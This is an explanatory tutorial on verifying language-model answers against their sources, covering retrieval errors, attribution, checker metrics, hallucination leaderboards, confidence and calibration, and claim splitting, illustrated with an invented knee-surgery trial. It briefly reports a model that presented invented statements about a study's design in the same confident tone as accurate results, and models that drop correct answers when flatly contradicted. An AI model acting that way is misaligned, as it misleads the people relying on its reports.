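# Checking a language model's answer against its sources before acting on it

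## What it means for an answer to be supported by a source

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its answers to questions about anything from drug doses to employment law read fluently whether or not there is evidence for them. Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination when it is false or when the sources the model had to work from don't support it. These are separate faults, and using one word for both causes a lot of confusion.

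Many developers try to reduce hallucination by giving the model documents to answer from. They usually do this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches passages from a document collection or the web and the model writes its answer from them. The answer often includes citations, so a reader can in principle open the source and compare. Checking an answer against its sources means making that comparison, by eye or with a program, before relying on the answer.

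### From a question to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into chunks, typically a few paragraphs long, and builds an index of them. When a question arrives, a search program picks out the chunks that most resemble it. In many systems, a second program then reranks those chunks and keeps only the best. The language model receives the selected chunks with the question and writes an answer, and either the model or another program adds citations.

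Each step can lose or distort information. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a question-answering system of the kind companies run and traced its errors to the steps that caused them. In one case, the cutting removed the sentence in which a travel firm introduced an online booking platform, and the model answered that the source did not specify the platform. In another, the question was about the financing of two companies, but every top-ranked chunk was about only one of them. A third question was about which of two defendants received the longer prison sentence. The search found the chunk with the eight-year sentence, but the reranker placed it too low to pass on, and the model named the defendant who got four years. The model can also introduce an error itself. Given passages about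 a company in 2018 that did not mention fundraising, it answered that the company had raised no funds in December of that year.

An automatic grader marked the system's answers wrong on 832 of 3,108 English questions. The team's classifier, itself built on a language model, attributed 239 of these errors to splitting the documents, 262 to the search, 59 to the reranking and 272 to writing the answer. This breakdown is rough, because people who reviewed 377 confirmed errors by hand agreed with the classifier about the responsible step only 57.8% of the time. They attributed a larger share of errors to the search (161) and a smaller share to the writing (93). On either count, at least two thirds of the errors arose before the model began writing the answer.

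An answer can match its passages perfectly and still be wrong if the right passage never reached the model. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for businesses, accounts for this by scoring correctness separately from faithfulness, which means support by the evidence the model had. A model that truthfully reports finding nothing is faithful, but it has still failed if the answer was in the files. Conversely, a response can contain the expected figures but add unsupported claims around them.

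In the system that Leung and colleagues built, their classifier attributed 34 of the 832 errors mainly to fabricated content and 178 to misreading of passages the model was given. So a reader who looks only for made-up facts will miss the more common error, in which the names and numbers all appear in the source but the answer connects them wrongly. The count leaves out errors in the documents themselves, which may be mistaken or out of date. It also leaves out errors from a citation step, which this system did not have and which may attach a source that does not support the sentence.

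### Four claims about an invented trial

The following passage is invented, and so are the trial it describes and the answer below it.

> In the Harwood trial, 412 adults were assigned at random to supervised exercise or usual care after knee replacement. At 12 months, 61% of the exercise group and 52% of the usual-care group could climb stairs unaided. Eleven people fell during exercise sessions.

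Someone asks whether supervised exercise is worth arranging after a knee replacement. The system retrieves the passage, and the model answers:

> The Harwood trial randomised 412 adults. Exercise raised unaided stair-climbing from 52% to 61%. Nobody fell during the sessions. The programme is now recommended nationally.

Each of the four sentences is a claim, meaning a single statement that someone can check on its own. Each also cites the passage, so all four look equally well sourced.

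*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for whether a passage supports a claim. A claim s, read as of a particular time, is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary reader would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree with the sentence "According to P, s". The definition includes the time because the truth of some claims depends on the date. For example, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false ten years after his death. The word "now" in the claim about a national recommendation also ties that claim to a date.

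The first claim is supported, since according to the passage the trial randomised 412 adults. The third is contradicted, since according to the passage eleven people fell. The fourth is also unsupported, but only because the passage contains nothing about recommendations. This distinction affects what a reader should do next. When a claim contradicts its cited source, one of the two must be wrong. A claim that is absent from the source might still be true, and the reader would need to check other sources to find out.

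The remaining claim is that exercise raised the stairs figure from 52% to 61%. In the passage, those percentages describe two different groups, both measured twelve months after the start. "Raised from 52% to 61%" reads most naturally as a change over time in one group, but the passage has no figure for what anyone could do at the beginning. A generous reader will accept the wording as shorthand for "compared with usual care", while a strict reader will reject it. "Raised" also implies that exercise caused the whole difference. Random assignment makes that reading reasonable, but the passage doesn't show how easily chance could have produced a nine-point gap.

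Most automatic checking relies on a stricter idea called entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is true. But even professional annotators disagree about what follows from a text, and cases like the stair-climbing claim are common enough that researchers have made categories for them. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) distinguishes sentences that the document supports explicitly, sentences that it supports implicitly, sentences that can be established only by adding general knowledge, and sentences that are fabricated. Annotators can also mark a sentence as ambiguous when more than one of these labels is defensible, as with the stair-climbing claim.

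Rashkin and colleagues give an example in which most readers would rely on outside knowledge without noticing. A source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three named films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the claim, a reader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the versions shown in cinemas, which the source specifies only for the first.

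A program that must return yes or no can't label a claim "arguable", so whoever sets it up has already decided, knowingly or not, how strictly it will treat borderline claims. A person can do better by rewriting the claim. Nobody would dispute that the passage supports the plainer statement "At 12 months, 61% of the exercise group and 52% of the usual-care group could climb stairs unaided".

### Supported and true

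Whether a source supports a claim doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues state that their test avoids judging factuality and leaves the quality of the source to other measures. A claim can therefore be supported but false, or true but unsupported. Suppose that the Harwood trial did enrol 412 people, that its own safety log lists fourteen falls where the passage has eleven, and that a national health body really has recommended the programme.

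| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the passage** | "The trial randomised 412 adults" | "Eleven people fell during exercise sessions" |
| **Not supported by the passage** | "The programme is now recommended nationally" | "Nobody fell during the sessions" |

Even a perfect check of an answer against its source passage will miss a false claim that the passage supports, because the mistake is in the passage. It will also flag a true claim that the passage doesn't support.

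How much that nuisance matters depends on what one set out to measure. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two standards. Let R be the reference text and c a claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. Under the first standard, reference faithfulness, an answer counts as hallucinated if R ⊨ c fails for any of its claims. Under the second, factual correctness, it counts as hallucinated only if R ⊨ ¬c holds for some claim, or if some specific, checkable claim is untrue. The Harwood answer fails both standards because of its claim about falls. If the sentence about falls were deleted and the one about stairs reworded, the answer would still be hallucinated under the first standard because R doesn't support the claim about the national recommendation,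 but not under the second, since that claim is true in this supposed case.

The choice changes results. The same team had people label 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness, then compared those labels with automatic ones, several of which came from language models acting as judges. For most pairings of judge and answering model, telling the judge to look for factual errors instead of missing support improved agreement with the human labels and reduced the surplus of wrongly flagged answers.

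Valjakka and colleagues limit their complaint to tests of general knowledge, where the reference is a short model answer and a true elaboration does no harm. They accept that support is often the right target when a system answers from documents. Support is surely the right place to start for someone about to act on a cited answer. A citation to the Harwood trial is not evidence of a national recommendation that the trial report never mentions, even if the recommendation exists. A reader can also check support by comparing two texts, whereas checking truth may take hours of research. Support alone is not enough, however, because the source must also deserve belief.

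### Measuring a checker

A checker is a program that takes a claim and a passage and judges whether the passage supports the claim. It can go wrong by flagging a supported claim or by passing an unsupported one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which error it makes. Suppose people have labelled 100 claims, 90 as supported and 10 as unsupported, and a checker then judges the same 100.

| | Checker passes | Checker flags | Total |
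|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported claims** | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| **Unsupported claims** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Total** | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The keep rate is the share of supported claims that the checker passes, here 81 of 90, or 90%. The catch rate is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, here 85%. Guessing gives 50%, and so does passing every claim, which keeps all the supported claims but catches none of the unsupported ones. Researchers prefer balanced accuracy to plain accuracy because passing every claim here would give a plain accuracy of 90%, slightly higher than this checker's 89%.

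Balanced accuracy doesn't show how often a flag is right. The checker in the table raised 17 flags, and only 8 were right, so someone who follows up a flag will find more than half the time that the claim was supported. The cause is the base rate, the share of claims that are unsupported before any check. At 10%, supported claims outnumber unsupported ones nine to one, so even a small error rate on the supported claims produces many wrong flags. With 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims, the same checker would raise 45 flags, 40 of them right, although its keep rate, catch rate and balanced accuracy would be unchanged.

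The results are better for the claims that passed. Only 2 of those 83 are unsupported, so a pass lowers the chance that a claim is unsupported from 10% to about 2.4%.

Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can also suit different jobs. One that keeps 95% of supported claims and catches 75% of unsupported ones will rarely waste a reader's time, while one that keeps 75% and catches 95% makes more sense where a missed error could injure someone. For this reason, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) publish both rates beside the average in *GauntletScore*, a report on a checker that their company sells. They treat a supported claim as the "positive" case, so their true-positive rate is the keep rate. Valjakka and colleagues treat a hallucination as the positive case, so their true-positive rate is the catch rate. Anyone comparing figures across papers first has to check which case each paper treats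 as positive.

Many checkers return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict, so someone has to pick the cut-off below which a claim counts as unsupported. Raising the cut-off catches more unsupported claims but also rejects more supported ones. Researchers evaluate the scores independently of any cut-off using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported claim scores lower than a randomly chosen supported one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a checker gives three supported claims scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and two unsupported claims 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a supported claim with an unsupported one, and the unsupported claim scores lower in five of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A high AUROC means that a good cut-off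 may exist, but it doesn't show where to set it or account for the base rate of unsupported claims.

### How common unsupported content is now

The best-known running count of hallucinations is a public leaderboard from Vectara, which sells software for retrieval systems, including a checker called HHEM. Vectara gives each model the text of more than 7,700 articles, from news stories to technical manuals, and asks for a short summary of each. It tells the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge. HHEM then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score under 0.5. The rate excludes refusals, so a model could improve its rate by declining to summarize the hard articles. For this reason, Vectara separately reports how often each model answered.

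In the table of 22 October 2026, as Hobbs and Hinson report it, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest models are among the most capable in existence, and the task is about as favourable as such tasks get, because the model is given the whole source and doesn't have to search for it. Using the latest model evidently doesn't prevent unsupported content.

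The percentages need careful handling because they come from Vectara's own checker. A checker that wrongly flagged 3% of sound summaries would account for about half of GPT-4.1's rate, and one that missed many hallucinations would make every model look better than it is. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) cite the limits of existing detection methods as their reason for building a second checker, FaithJudge, in which a language model judges new answers with the help of hallucinations that people have already marked. FaithJudge covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. On its leaderboard, GPT-4.1 had a rate of 11.94% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.65% (*EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, 2025), the reverse of their order on the first leaderboard. Both the checker and the tasks differ, so we can't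 tell which caused the change, but a gap of a point or two on either leaderboard is a poor reason for choosing a model.

The rates also depend on the choice of articles. When Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with the present set of longer, harder ones, rates rose across the board. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, new at the time, had a rate of 13.6%, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%. Rates are likely to be lower than the leaderboard suggests for short, plain documents and higher for technical manuals.

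The leaderboard also measures support rather than truth, so a model can be flagged for adding a correct date from memory, which the task doesn't allow.

The figures are for whole summaries, but they are easy to misread as a base rate for claims. If 10% of summaries are bad, each summary contains ten claims, and each bad summary has just one unsupported claim, then only 1% of the claims are unsupported. The checker in the worked example above would flag 107 of 1,000 such claims, and 8 of those flags would be right.

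## What a model's confidence says about its answer

Checking a model's confidence takes less effort than any other check, because it requires no sources and at most a few more questions to the model. Researchers measure confidence by reading the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced, comparing its answers when they ask the same question repeatedly, asking it to state its confidence as a percentage, or looking for hedges such as "probably" in its prose.

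All four estimate the chance that an answer is right, and none directly measures whether the cited passage supports it. If a model's training data included a national recommendation for the exercise programme, the model could give the fourth Harwood claim with high confidence, and perhaps correctly, even though the passage contains nothing about recommendations.

### The probabilities of the words

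At each step, a model gives every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) a probability and then picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place. For an answer r made of N tokens, given an input x:

P(r | x) = p(r₁ | x) × p(r₂ | r₁, x) × … × p(r_N | r₁ … r_{N−1}, x)

The product of the token probabilities tends to be lower for longer answers. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.66, and eight give 0.43, although the probability per token is the same. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean, which is P(r | x)^(1/N) for an answer of N tokens and equals 0.9 in both cases. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean.

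An average can still hide low confidence in the one token that matters. Suppose "The Harwood trial randomised 412 adults" takes ten tokens, and the number is a single token with a probability of 0.4 while the other nine each have 0.99. The plain average is 0.93, which looks safe. Some methods therefore give more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested one of these methods, MARS, on answers written from retrieved passages and found that it did no better than the simpler scores.

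Token probability carries some information about whether an answer is right. *AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) describes a question-answering system that fetches more passages when its confidence is low. Its confidence score combines the mean token probability, the agreement between the answer and the evidence, and the spread of the search scores. Of these, only token probability strongly predicted whether an answer was right. In the clearest result, on a set of short factual questions, 57.6% of the high-confidence answers matched the reference answer exactly, and none of the low-confidence ones did. In this small study, run on one laptop, a low score was therefore a good reason to reject an answer, but more than four in ten high-confidence answers still weren't exact matches.

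Most readers can't use this signal directly, because chat windows don't show token probabilities and developers can't get them from many commercial models either. For those models, Kamthan used agreement among repeated answers instead.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Details that the model has good grounds for tend to recur, while invented ones tend to change. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly and sometimes wrongly. They call such wrong and arbitrary answers confabulations.

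Simply comparing the wording would exaggerate the disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues therefore group the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. They ask the question ten times and put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

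H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose someone asks ten times how many people took part in the Harwood trial. Seven answers amount to 412, two to 421 and one to 214. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 0.80

Entropy is measured here in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. An entropy of 0.80 nats is about the same as that of a choice between slightly more than two equally likely answers. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and ten answers that all differ have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30.

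This version needs only the answers. A fuller version weights each group by the token probabilities of its members, and the two performed similarly. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, so a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one in 79% of random pairs. Entropy computed without grouping reached 0.691. Those models date from 2023 and earlier and answered without documents, so the figures do not predict how the method would perform on a current system.

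The grouping step can mistake a difference in detail for a difference in meaning. When asked when a television service launched, one model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes just the year. The method counted these as different meanings and marked a correct answer as uncertain. The Harwood question could produce the same false alarm if some answers were "412 adults" and others "412 people who had had a knee replacement".

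Longer answers need an extra step, because a second attempt at the whole Harwood answer might cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropies for each claim.

Low entropy rules out only arbitrary errors. Suppose the trial's safety log lists fourteen falls but the passage says eleven. A model that reads the passage correctly will answer "eleven" ten times out of ten, with an entropy of 0, and be wrong every time. The same happens if the search returns the trial's early registration instead of its results, and all ten answers give the planned enrolment of 450. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with consistent errors, including misconceptions that a model has learned from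 its training data.

### Stated percentages and hedges

Asking the model for a percentage takes one extra line in the question and works with any model. But the number is itself generated text, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may partly reflect how the model follows instructions or the wording of the request. It helps to ask about each claim separately, because a single "90%" for the Harwood answer would cover both the correct number of participants and the false claim about falls.

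If a model abandons its answer when told it is wrong, that is weak evidence that the answer was bad, at least for some models. *Certainty robustness* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their behaviour when challenged in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, yet it was extremely prone to change its answer when flatly contradicted. Gemini 3 Pro did well on both measures.

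Hedges are harder to measure, because readers attach different probabilities to the same word. Yeh and colleagues represent a hedged sentence by a distribution of perceived probabilities instead of a single number. They use a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, which has mean α/(α + β) and concentration α + β. A high concentration means readers largely agree about how confident the sentence sounds.

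A program can use the same representation to put better hedges into an answer. For the ten Harwood samples, with seven in the largest group, the method sets α to 7 and β to 3, which gives a mean of 0.7. It then adjusts the mean with a correction fitted on earlier answers known to be right or wrong. If answers with 70% agreement had been right only half the time, the correction would move the mean to about 0.5. The program looks up hedges whose perceived confidence is close to the corrected distribution, and a model rewrites the sentence with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% for five open models. However, language models rated how confident each hedge sounded, so the result doesn't show how people would read the rewritten sentences.

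Without such treatment, the absence of a hedge is weak evidence that a claim is correct. All four sentences of the Harwood answer are equally unhedged. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a real case from work on the paper. Claude Fable 5, which was helping to draft it, presented accurate tables of results and three invented statements about the study's design in the same tone. Sánchez found the inventions by checking the files.

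### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores can be good in two separate ways. They are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that 90% of the answers scored at 90% are correct. They rank well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, even if the scores themselves are too high or too low.

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. For each bin B they take the gap between the share of right answers, acc(B), and the mean confidence, conf(B). They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it, |B|:

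ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets 72 right. All the answers fall in one bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.72 − 0.90| = 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

AUROC measures how often a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. A third measure, the Brier score, is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better. The table applies all three measures to the same 100 answers with three different sets of stated confidence.

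| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.180 | 0.5 | 0.234 |
| 72% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.202 |
| 96% for the 72 right answers, 92% for the 28 wrong ones | 0.229 | 1 | 0.238 |

The scores in the last row are the worst calibrated, but they would be the most useful for deciding which answers to check, since setting aside every answer scored below 95% removes all the errors. The scores in the middle row are perfectly calibrated but don't help with that choice, because they are all the same. Miscalibration is also easier to fix. Anyone with a record of past answers could learn that a score of 92% from this model means the answer is wrong, but no adjustment can rank answers that all have the same score.

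ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. If narrower bins separated the 92% answers from the 96% ones, the last row's ECE would rise from 0.229 to 0.286, even though the answers were the same. This is why ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score as their main measure.

### How well calibrated current models are

In the most relevant recent test, Sánchez, who works at the company Toryx, asked six leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents. Each model answered every question three times using only the files that contained the answer, and three times using a full folder where the evidence was buried among other files. Each time, it had to give an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a list of the files it relied on.

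In the easier condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its mean confidence was 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Scores that are all this high are of little use for ranking answers. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. It stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, with a mean of 94.5%, and 94.8% of those were right. When the evidence was buried, its answers in that range had a mean confidence of 93.5%, and 88.9% were right. But when it stated between 80% and 89%, only about 65% of its answers were right in either condition.

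Across all six models in the harder condition, 120 of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence (72%) had a confidence of 80 or above. Sánchez cautions that the automatic grader failed some right answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where the reference had "$8.4 million". Provisional regrading lowered the share to about half. The same fault probably inflates GPT-5.6 Sol's 16-point gap. Even at the lower figure, trusting every answer with a confidence of 80 or above would have let through about half of the errors.

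The gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy is larger on harder questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a leaderboard for 2,500 very difficult academic questions, on which models also state their confidence. When it launched, models typically got under 10% right and had calibration errors above 80 points. The top entry has since reached 54.8% right, with an error of 39 points. Better accuracy alone could explain the smaller error. A model that always states 90% confidence has an error of 80 points if 10% of its answers are right and 35 points if 55% are. The second entry is more encouraging because its error was only 20 points, with 46.5% right.

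The same models can look excellent on other questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions on spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, recalling particular words from books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about level with a human volunteer's 0.105. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence gives 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models.

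Claude Opus 4.6 tended to state too little confidence on all four kinds of question. But on the academic exam it had a calibration error of 46 points and got 34.4% of its answers right, according to Scale's figures for February 2026, which the encyclopaedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces. Calibration evidently depends on both the model and the type of question, so a good figure from one benchmark does not guarantee good calibration on questions about knee surgery.

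The highest confidence ratings matter most to someone about to act on an answer, and their reliability also varies between models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence on a five-level scale. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an average calibration error of 0.12. At the highest confidence level, though, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008, while Gemini 3.1's was still 0.12. The paper found that high ratings from most of the other models were unsafe to rely on.

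Token probabilities are no safer to read as percentages. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports a mean expected calibration error of 0.626 for the probabilities GPT-5.5 assigned to its judgements of social-science research, and 0.701 for GPT-5.2. Both models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the figures probably don't show the models' best performance.

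Developers can train a model to be better calibrated. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model based on both its answer and its stated confidence p. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2qp − p², which is highest when the model states its true chance of being right (p = q). Training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Ordinary users can't retrain a commercial model, but the result suggests that poor calibration comes from training and that developers could reduce it.

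### What retrieved passages do to confidence

Giving a model passages to work from usually improves its answers, but it can also raise its confidence in the answers that are still wrong. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three set-ups: answering from memory, searching when prompted to, and searching after being trained to do it well. On a set of real search-engine questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 34.3% and then to 43.1%. On the questions the model got wrong in all three set-ups, its mean confidence rose from 0.879 to 0.901 and then to 0.948. Much of that increase came with the training, so search alone doesn't explain it.

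Running code had the opposite effect. On competition mathematics, mean confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.968 to 0.868 when the trained model could execute programs. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to code giving a definite result that can expose a mistake, whereas search results are noisy and ambiguous.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested which kinds of passages worsen a model's calibration. They first tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four question sets, using ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia with three passages per question. Average ECE was above 0.4 for every model. They then gave the models the right passage, either alone or with two others of a single type: false passages supporting a wrong answer, passages on the topic that didn't answer the question, or irrelevant passages. The table shows the averages for one of the models,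 Llama-3.1-8B, with ranges for different positions of the right passage.

| Passages given to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage only | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| Right passage and two on the topic | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 |
| Right passage and two irrelevant ones | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 |
| Right passage and two false ones | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 |
| False passages only | 0.777 | 0.416 |

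When the model was given only the right passage, its confidence was fairly trustworthy. Unhelpful passages raised its average stated confidence, even when they had nothing to do with the question. With false passages, average confidence stayed about the same as with the right passage alone, although the answers were much worse. Confidence also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. When the model was given only false passages, a right answer had less than an even chance of having higher confidence than a wrong one.

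In one case, the question was about the home planet of a character in *The Simpsons*, and the passages named three different planets. The model noted the conflict, picked one of the false answers as the most directly stated, and gave its confidence as 80%. If a search for the Harwood trial also returned two careless summaries reporting no falls, a model could answer "Nobody fell during the sessions" with the same confidence.

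Liu and colleagues trained the models on about 2,000 examples to judge the passages before answering. The models learned to ignore irrelevant passages, and to fall back on their own knowledge when passages conflicted or none was useful. On the *Simpsons* question, the stated confidence dropped to 10%. Training reduced average ECE by about a quarter to a third, but it was still poor, at between 0.26 and 0.34 depending on the model. One of the four models also lost about 5% in accuracy.

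These models are small, and current ones may cope better. In Sánchez's test, burying the evidence by adding noise to the folder widened GPT-5.6 Sol's gap in the top band by just over one point and Fable 5's by about five. But noise is a milder disturbance than passages written to support a wrong answer.

Signals drawn from token probabilities and repeated answers have the same weakness. Soudani and colleagues tested them with two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, sampling ten answers to each question. One score roughly counts the distinct meanings among those answers. For Mistral on one question set, it fell from 4.18 without a passage to 1.08 with either the right passage or an irrelevant one, so the answers became just as uniform when the passage could not answer the question.

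To identify what has gone wrong, Soudani and colleagues set out five requirements, which they call axioms, for how uncertainty should change when a model receives a passage. They assume the passage is truthful and consistent. The last column of the table shows how Llama 2's average semantic entropy changed on the same question set. These values are on a different scale from those in the worked example because the calculation uses token probabilities.

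| Effect of the passage | Uncertainty should | Without passage → with passage |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays the same, and the passage supports it | Fall | 3.8 → 3.2 |
| Answer stays the same, and the passage contradicts it | Rise | 4.2 → 3.5 |
| Answer changes from wrong to right | Fall | 4.9 → 3.0 |
| Answer changes from right to wrong | Rise | 4.2 → 3.6 |
| Answer stays the same, and the passage is irrelevant | Stay about the same | 3.9 → 4.3 |

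The method meets the two requirements for a fall, but it would also meet them if any relevant passage lowered uncertainty, which is nearly what happens. Uncertainty fell even when the passage contradicted the answer. In the last row, average entropy over all the questions also fell when the passage was irrelevant, but that fall must have come from answers that changed, since entropy rose for the answers that stayed the same. The irrelevant passage drew the model to a new answer, which it then gave more consistently.

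None of the methods that Soudani and colleagues tested met all five requirements. To fix this, they multiply the uncertainty by a factor that depends mostly on whether the passage supports the answer, as judged by a separate checker. With their settings, the factor for an unchanged answer is 0.2 if the passage fully supports it and 1.15 if the passage doesn't support it at all. The 0.80 nats in the participant example would become 0.16 or 0.92. The fix raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on all three question sets, for instance from 0.638 to 0.725 on the one in the table.

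The improvement comes largely from comparing the answer with the passage, a step that a reader might have hoped to skip by relying on the model's confidence. Multiplication also doesn't help when the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, because the entropy is 0 and stays 0 whatever the factor.

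## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

A sentence is often too large to check as a single claim, because part of it can be right and part wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 separate facts per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A checker given such a sentence whole may pass it because the source supports part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists this among the recurring errors of its own system.

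### The procedure on the Harwood answer

Suppose the Harwood answer had a fifth sentence, "So it is well worth arranging." Splitting it into claims takes four steps.

The first step is to set aside opinions and advice, because no passage can show them to be true or false. The new sentence is advice, so it goes on a separate list for later.

The second step is to split any sentence that makes more than one statement. It is hard to know where to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This divides naturally into one claim per state, but someone could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". A workable rule is to split only into pieces that could each be false while the others were true. This rule separates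 the two states' bans but excludes "California exists", which must be true if California implemented a ban.

The third step is to replace pronouns and vague references with what they refer to, using only the question and the rest of the answer. Someone who fills a gap from the source passage may correct an error in the answer without noticing it.

Each claim should keep its qualifiers from the answer, including dates, the group it applies to, and words like "may" and "up to". A source that supports "exercise may cut recovery time by up to a month" doesn't support "exercise cuts recovery time by a month".

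| Sentence in the answer | Claim to check (additions in brackets) |
|---|---|
| The Harwood trial randomised 412 adults. | Unchanged |
| Exercise raised unaided stair-climbing from 52% to 61%. | Either: among people who exercised, the share rose from 52% to 61%. Or: the share was 61% with exercise and 52% without it. |
| Nobody fell during the sessions. | Nobody fell during the [Harwood trial's exercise] sessions. |
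| The programme is now recommended nationally. | [Supervised exercise after knee replacement] is recommended nationally [country not given] [at the date of the answer]. |
| So it is well worth arranging. | None, since this is advice |

The stair-climbing sentence gets two entries because it has two readings, of which the passage supports only the second.

A careless split would produce "52% of people could climb stairs unaided" and "61% of people could climb stairs unaided". Both percentages are in the passage, so a lenient checker would pass both claims and make a doubtful sentence look well supported. Worse, an answer that swapped the groups, giving 52% with exercise and 61% without, would split into the same two claims. The passage contradicts that answer, but a checker couldn't detect this from the claims because they omit the groups.

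### From FActScore to Claimify

Min and colleagues made this kind of splitting a standard way of scoring models. For an answer y that contains a set of facts A, and a trusted source C, the score is the share of facts that C supports:

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[a is supported by C], summed over every fact a in A

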